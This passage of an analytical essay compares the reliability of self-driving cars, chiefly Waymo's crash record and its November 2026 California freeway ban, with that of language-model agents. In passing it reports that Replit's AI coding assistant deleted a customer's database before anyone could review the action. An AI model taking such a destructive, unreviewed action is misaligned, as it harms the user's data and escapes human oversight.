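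However, tasks that are easy to check are also easier to learn. Ord points out that a computer can score every task in METR's set automatically, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. The tests that catch bad code can also reward a model for good code, millions of times over. By contrast, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that agents struggled in messier settings where they got no clear feedback. Gigaflow's simulator gave a driving network clear feedback by detecting every crash at almost no cost. Some of the apparent difference between language and driving therefore comes from how easily a developer can detect the software's failures.

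Software loses this advantage when an agent acts directly. A reviewer can reject bad code, but Replit's assistant deleted the database before anyone could review the decision. The more actions of this kind a company lets its agents take, the closer their reliability has to come to that of a driverless car.

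## Cars on the road with and without a human backstop

Companies offer driving software held to two different safety bars. Supervised systems have a person at the wheel to catch their mistakes, and driverless taxis do not. Both drive on much the same roads, so comparing them is a rough natural experiment. If only the high safety bar delayed driverless cars, supervised systems should have reached the public early and worked about as well as early chatbots did.

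### Supervised driving

Supervised systems arrived early. In October 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, Tesla released Autopilot, which steered and kept its distance from the car ahead while the driver watched. Other carmakers followed. Such systems are widely available, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund.

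Autopilot was meant for main roads with clear markings, which are a small part of driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a closer equivalent to a general chatbot because it also attempts city streets, with a driver supervising. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, Tesla opened Full Self-Driving to every North American customer who had bought the option. So with a low safety bar, broad products of both kinds reached the public at the same time, although engineers had worked on driving for far longer.

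Tesla reported about 1.1 million active users of Full Self-Driving at the end of 2025, roughly one for every eight cars it had ever delivered. Comparing that total with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users reveals little about which software is better, because ChatGPT's users did not have to buy a car first. The small share of Tesla owners who use Full Self-Driving is more informative, although the price deters some of them and many older cars cannot run the current version.

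In an independent test in 2024, AMCI Testing, an American firm that evaluates cars, drove a Tesla on Full Self-Driving for more than 1,000 miles, and its drivers had to intervene about once every 13 miles. If interventions come at random, a ten-mile trip has a 46% chance of needing none, which is about 0.3 nines per trip. Princeton's figures for a recent language-model agent were 0.4 and 0.7 nines per task. People used both kinds of product, though they were far from reliable, because someone was checking.

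That similarity fits the higher-bar explanation, but self-driving could still be the harder task, since drivers may be making up for software that has improved slowly. Human drivers average one police-reported crash every 301,000 miles. Software that needs an intervention every 13 miles would have to gain 4.4 nines to match that, which would take 7 to 11 years at the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla. But most interventions don't prevent a crash. If only one in a hundred does, the gap is 2.4 nines, or 4 to 6 years. Tesla's own safety figures can't settle the question, because they give the distance between crashes with a driver supervising, and so measure the driver and the software together.

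A company also cannot move smoothly from the low bar for supervised driving to the high one for driverless cars. IIHS warns that supervision is monotonous, that drivers' attention fades, and that many of them trust the technology too much. Software that errs every 10,000 miles may be more dangerous in practice than software that errs every 13 miles, because drivers stop watching when errors are rare. Google gave up its early plans for a supervised product after employees testing one stopped paying attention to the road. Its project, now Waymo, pursued driverless operation instead.

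Freely available software drives very badly without a supervisor. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source program for driverless cars, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). The software showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as people.

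### Slow robots and closed mines

Pavement delivery robots help to separate the effect of the safety bar from the difficulty of the task. Their safety bar is low, because a small robot at walking pace can hardly hurt anyone. Their task is also easier, since a slow robot has time to stop and plan its next move or wait for remote help. Starship Technologies, the best-known operator, started regular commercial deliveries in 2018 and had reported more than eight million by 2025. Yet its service began only two years before Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix. If the risk of injury were the only obstacle, we would expect delivery robots to have arrived much earlier than driverless taxis, though they also had to compete with cheap human couriers.

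Driverless trucks in mines face a high safety bar but an easier task than cars on public roads. A loaded haul truck can weigh several hundred tonnes and would crush anyone in its way, but mining companies have run such trucks without drivers since 2008. The mine keeps out children and cyclists, tracks every vehicle and can redesign its roads to suit the trucks. With most surprises removed, driverless vehicles met a demanding safety standard 12 years before Waymo's public service. This suggests that much of the difficulty of public roads comes from the long tail of rare situations and from other people, and that a high safety bar alone need not delay a vehicle for long. A mine can also afford expensive equipment on each truck more easily than a taxi company can.

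### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly all of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Austin, with a few in Atlanta. It compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

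| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Lead over people in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 1.3 |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 0.7 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 0.7 |

The first row includes only three serious crashes, so chance could have affected it a good deal, but the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

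The human crash figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts usually have more crashes. For injuries of any severity, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes is still about 74%, compared with 82% with it.

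Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the rate of injury crashes over 7.1 million miles was 80% lower than for human drivers, and the rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. In a later paper covering 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

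According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars also found 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than among drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with drivers of the newest cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids, so modern equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

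Outside researchers found a smaller advantage by another method. IIHS reviewed 736 crash reports from several companies, covering 2021 to 2024, and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers in the same places. They also had 81% fewer injury crashes. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because people report only about half of their crashes, while a company has strong reasons to report all of its own.

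A growing share of the remaining crashes are of a kind that better software may not prevent. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, while its own cars had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. Those 88 were almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

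This may explain why Waymo's lead over human drivers in injury crashes has hardly grown, from 80% at 7.1 million miles to 82% at 271.3 million, a gain of 0.05 nines. The comparison is loose because the cities and the method changed in between. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also reports, from its own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. But the injury record does not show Karpathy's march of nines. If other people cause most of the remaining injuries, the software could become ten times better without changing the total much.

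### Objections to the record

One complaint is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. This is a limited problem for the crash data, because federal rules require Waymo to report crashes and anyone can repeat the count. It is a bigger problem for the mileage, which Waymo discloses voluntarily. IIHS complains that other companies don't disclose their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

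Waymo also chooses where it drives. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that its cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The cities in the record get hardly any snow, and Waymo cannot adjust its comparison for the time of day. The choice of city also affects the size of the reduction. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was fairly steady across areas, at 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction was larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mainly because people crash so often in San Francisco. IIHS counted all police-reportable crashes and found the opposite pattern, a reduction of 35% in San Francisco and 71% in Los Angeles. The city-by-city percentages are evidently much less reliable than the overall result.

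Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive slightly more than Waymo's 271.3 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it matches the human death rate. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo's software has also changed over those miles.

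Crash records also omit problems that don't involve a crash. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Federal crash data rarely includes such delays, so Waymo's percentages do not reflect them.

None of these objections gives much reason to think that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. Present methods can therefore match human drivers on injuries in a limited domain. The public may want more. Reimer thinks human performance is a reasonable starting point, but that a company has "gotta be magnitudes safer" as it expands. If a magnitude means a factor of ten, Waymo has achieved one for serious injuries and nearly one for injuries overall.

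### Tesla and the Chinese services

Tesla now also runs driverless taxis, but only in Texas and Florida. It had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Tesla claims that these taxis have caused no injuries since the service began in Austin in mid-2025. This claim covers only injuries the taxis caused, whereas Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and it means little without the number of miles driven.

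Tesla could supply convincing evidence quickly. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 800,000 miles without one to show that it does better. Assuming each car drove 50 miles a day, 1,500 cars would cover that distance in 11 days. Meanwhile, the Los Angeles Times reports that the federal regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, the day after its launch in Austin.

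China has large driverless services too. The search company Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides on its Apollo Go service in the third quarter of 2025. That October it reported more than 250,000 a week, about half of what Waymo provides now. Pony.ai and WeRide also carry passengers without drivers in Chinese cities. Ride counts do not measure how often the cars fail, so we cannot yet use these services to confirm Waymo's safety result. But they show that several teams, working under different regulators, have run cars with nobody at the wheel.

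### The freeway ban of November 2026

Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, had aimed at freeways since 2009 and began carrying passengers on them in November 2025. Just before the launch, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Freeways have no pedestrians or junctions, but a rare mistake happens at high speed.

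In April and May 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix missed signs for closed ramps and drove into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Seven more in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars. (In the United States, a recall can be a software update that the company sends to the cars.) Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

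The same thing happened again in the autumn, when Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

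Waymo responded on 6 November by limiting where its cars could go, to make them less likely to meet closed lanes. On 9 November three more cars drove into a construction zone marked with cones. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, reports this sequence from the recall filings and says Waymo added more limits on 10 and 11 November. None of the 11 entries led to a collision or an injury.

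On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets the same day, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The news became public on 17 November.

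The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The department stressed that the November incidents came after both an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections.

Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. The recall for closed lanes, number 26E086, had no permanent remedy when Rivers described it on 30 November, so the cars stayed off freeways. The other, 26E087, concerned police hand signals. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates the crash behind it to 8 May 2026. An officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction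 looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. Waymo has linked no other crash to this fault, and it finished updating the fleet on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reports that Waymo continued to expand its city service in early December by letting teenagers ride alone in Tampa and several other cities. At the time, its freeway driving was still limited to tests with a specialist at the wheel.

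### A strict bar

The California order is good evidence that driverless cars are held to a higher standard than the human crash rate. Waymo lost access to freeways in five metropolitan areas over incidents in which nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. A person who drove between the cones might be fined, but the state would not stop other people from using the road.

There are sensible reasons to treat software more strictly. One program drives all 4,488 cars, so a fault in one is probably shared by all of them, and the number of dangerous entries grows with the fleet. Eleven entries without a collision are also weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry (0.76^11 ≈ 0.05). Even a far smaller risk would be alarming at freeway speed near people working on foot.

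Waymo's good safety record could not resolve the DMV's concern, because the human benchmark leaves out freeways and a car that drives through a closed lane without touching anything is not counted as a crash. Nobody routinely records how often human drivers enter closed lanes and come out unharmed, so there is no human figure to compare with. The department may therefore have asked for more than human performance, or for something that most people manage easily.

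The cars' reliability depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. At 500,000 trips a week, Waymo provided about 2.9 million trips in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, so 11 failures amount to 5.4 nines of reliability per trip. Suppose one trip in ten used a freeway and one freeway trip in a hundred met a closure (both figures are invented). The cars then met about 2,900 closures and got 11 wrong, which is 2.4 nines. On those assumptions, passengers would almost never see the fault, but road crews would see about one in every 260 approaching cars drive through the cones.

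### A lack of understanding?

People who argue that rare situations need general understanding have cones and police officers in mind. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, took this view of the freeway incidents. He said in an interview quoted by WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road, but often "it can't understand context". We can use the recall filings to check this against what the cars did. The table draws on three NHTSA filings: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) for school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) for floods and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the first construction-zone recall. For hand signals, it draws on the press accounts above.

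| Situation | What the car detected | What it did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School bus with flashing lights | The bus, for which it stopped or began to stop | Set off again before the lights went out or the stop arm folded back |
| Flooded lane on a faster road | Water that might be too deep | Slowed down but did not always stop |
| Freeway construction zone | Sometimes not the zone at all | Drove in at speed, in some cases because it gave priority to avoiding other hazards |
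| Officer directing traffic | The signal to stop, which it obeyed | Set off when traffic hid the officer |

In three of the four cases, the car detected what mattered and then responded badly, so failing to see was at most part of the problem. Riggs's description fits these cases well. A person who knows why the officer is standing there also knows that the order still holds when a passing lorry blocks their view of the officer.

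But a gap in ordinary engineering would produce the same behaviour. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo traced the hand-signal crash to software that stopped following the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. A programmer can add a rule that the car must wait until someone tells it to go, which requires no general intelligence. Engineers also know how to correct software that sets the wrong priority between two hazards, as happened in the construction zones.

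If a car lacks general understanding, each fix should cover the cases engineers have described and leave similar ones unsolved. Waymo's record with school buses and construction zones supports this view. Waymo updated its software late in 2025, and The Straits Times reports that most of the school-bus violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after the company said it had deployed the fix. Waymo's cars also entered 13 construction zones in April and May, and after an update they had 11 more incidents in 40 days. Unless Waymo's freeway traffic had grown enormously in between, that update did not come close to reducing incidents tenfold.

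A slow march of nines could also explain this, since most fixes for rare faults fall short and the next one may still work. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how many closures Waymo's cars encountered and how many they mishandled, before and after each update.

The incidents also show a weakness in limiting the domain. Waymo first tried to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but three still got in. A company can exclude snow by checking the forecast, but to exclude road works it has to know about each one before a car arrives. Road authorities could help by publishing closures in a form that cars can read, which would make the task easier without making the software more capable.

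### Cruise in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her too. The taxi stopped, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had withheld information about the crash. Cruise halted its service nationwide and recalled 950 cars. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

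The software's error resembles Waymo's. The Cruise car had detected a collision, and pulling over is normally the cautious response, but it was disastrous with a person underneath. The regulator had much stronger grounds for acting in 2023, with a severe injury and a dispute about candour. In 2026 it acted after a pattern of near misses, but the penalty was narrower, and Waymo could still operate on city streets. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) attributes the narrower penalty to rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026, which allow it to restrict one part of a service. A lighter penalty is easier to impose, so the November order does not by itself show that regulators have become less tolerant.

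Cruise also shows how much a company can lose from a single event. One terrible answer from a chatbot may embarrass its maker, and Replit survived the deletion of a customer's database. After Cruise, any driverless company had reason to be more careful and expand more slowly than the crash statistics alone would require.

### Remote staff, maps and money

Some obstacles to self-driving would remain even if the software drove perfectly and the public tolerated as many crashes from it as from human drivers. These obstacles are separate from both the difficulty of learning to drive and the safety bar.

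Remote assistance is one of the costs, though perhaps a small one. Waymo told an American senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each car's share is less than 50 cents an hour. The number of assistants also limits how much help the cars can get. If every car were on the road and every assistant were constantly busy, a car would have someone's attention for 2.3% of its journey. Cruise's chief executive said in 2023 that its cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. Shares this low make Karpathy's suspicion of a hidden driver look exaggerated, but they do not show how many calls needed a judgment the software could not make. Reimer still objects to calling the service autonomous, telling Sataua that "there is a lot of human components behind the scenes".

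Mapping and weather slow the spread of self-driving cars from city to city. Waymo has to survey a city's streets before it can offer rides there, and then keep the maps up to date, whereas a language-model company can serve a new city without any local preparation. Kara Kockelman, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Texas Public Radio that permissive state rules drew Waymo and Tesla to Texas and that mild weather may have helped. Both companies have concentrated on the southern states, and Waymo goes no further north than Denver.

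Karpathy thought money was the main reason driverless fleets were still small. He told Patel in October 2025 that they were not yet economical, because a company has to pay for the cars, their operation and maintenance, and the investment behind the system. Waymo's fleet has grown since then, but a rough calculation suggests why he might still be right. With 500,000 trips a week and 4,488 cars, each car makes about 16 trips a day, or 29,000 in five years. Suppose that a car with its sensors costs $110,000 more than an ordinary taxi, and that a human driver would cost $15 a trip (both figures are invented). Over five years, the extra equipment costs about $4 a trip, so Waymo saves $11 a trip, from which it must still pay for remote staff, cleaning and maps.

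Even if it kept the whole $11, it would earn less than $300 million a year from 26 million trips. At that rate, recovering $10 billion of development costs would take about 35 years. The $10 billion is also an invented figure, but it is plausible for such a project. With ten times as many trips, recovering it would take three and a half years. A driverless service can therefore cover the cost of each ride and still lose money for years, and it has to become very large before the investment pays off.

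The safety bar also affects these sums. After the freeway ban, Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said Waymo needs freeways to reach airports. WFTV quoted him as calling airport trips "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock". Passengers can still get to San Francisco's airport on surface streets, but the ride is slow.
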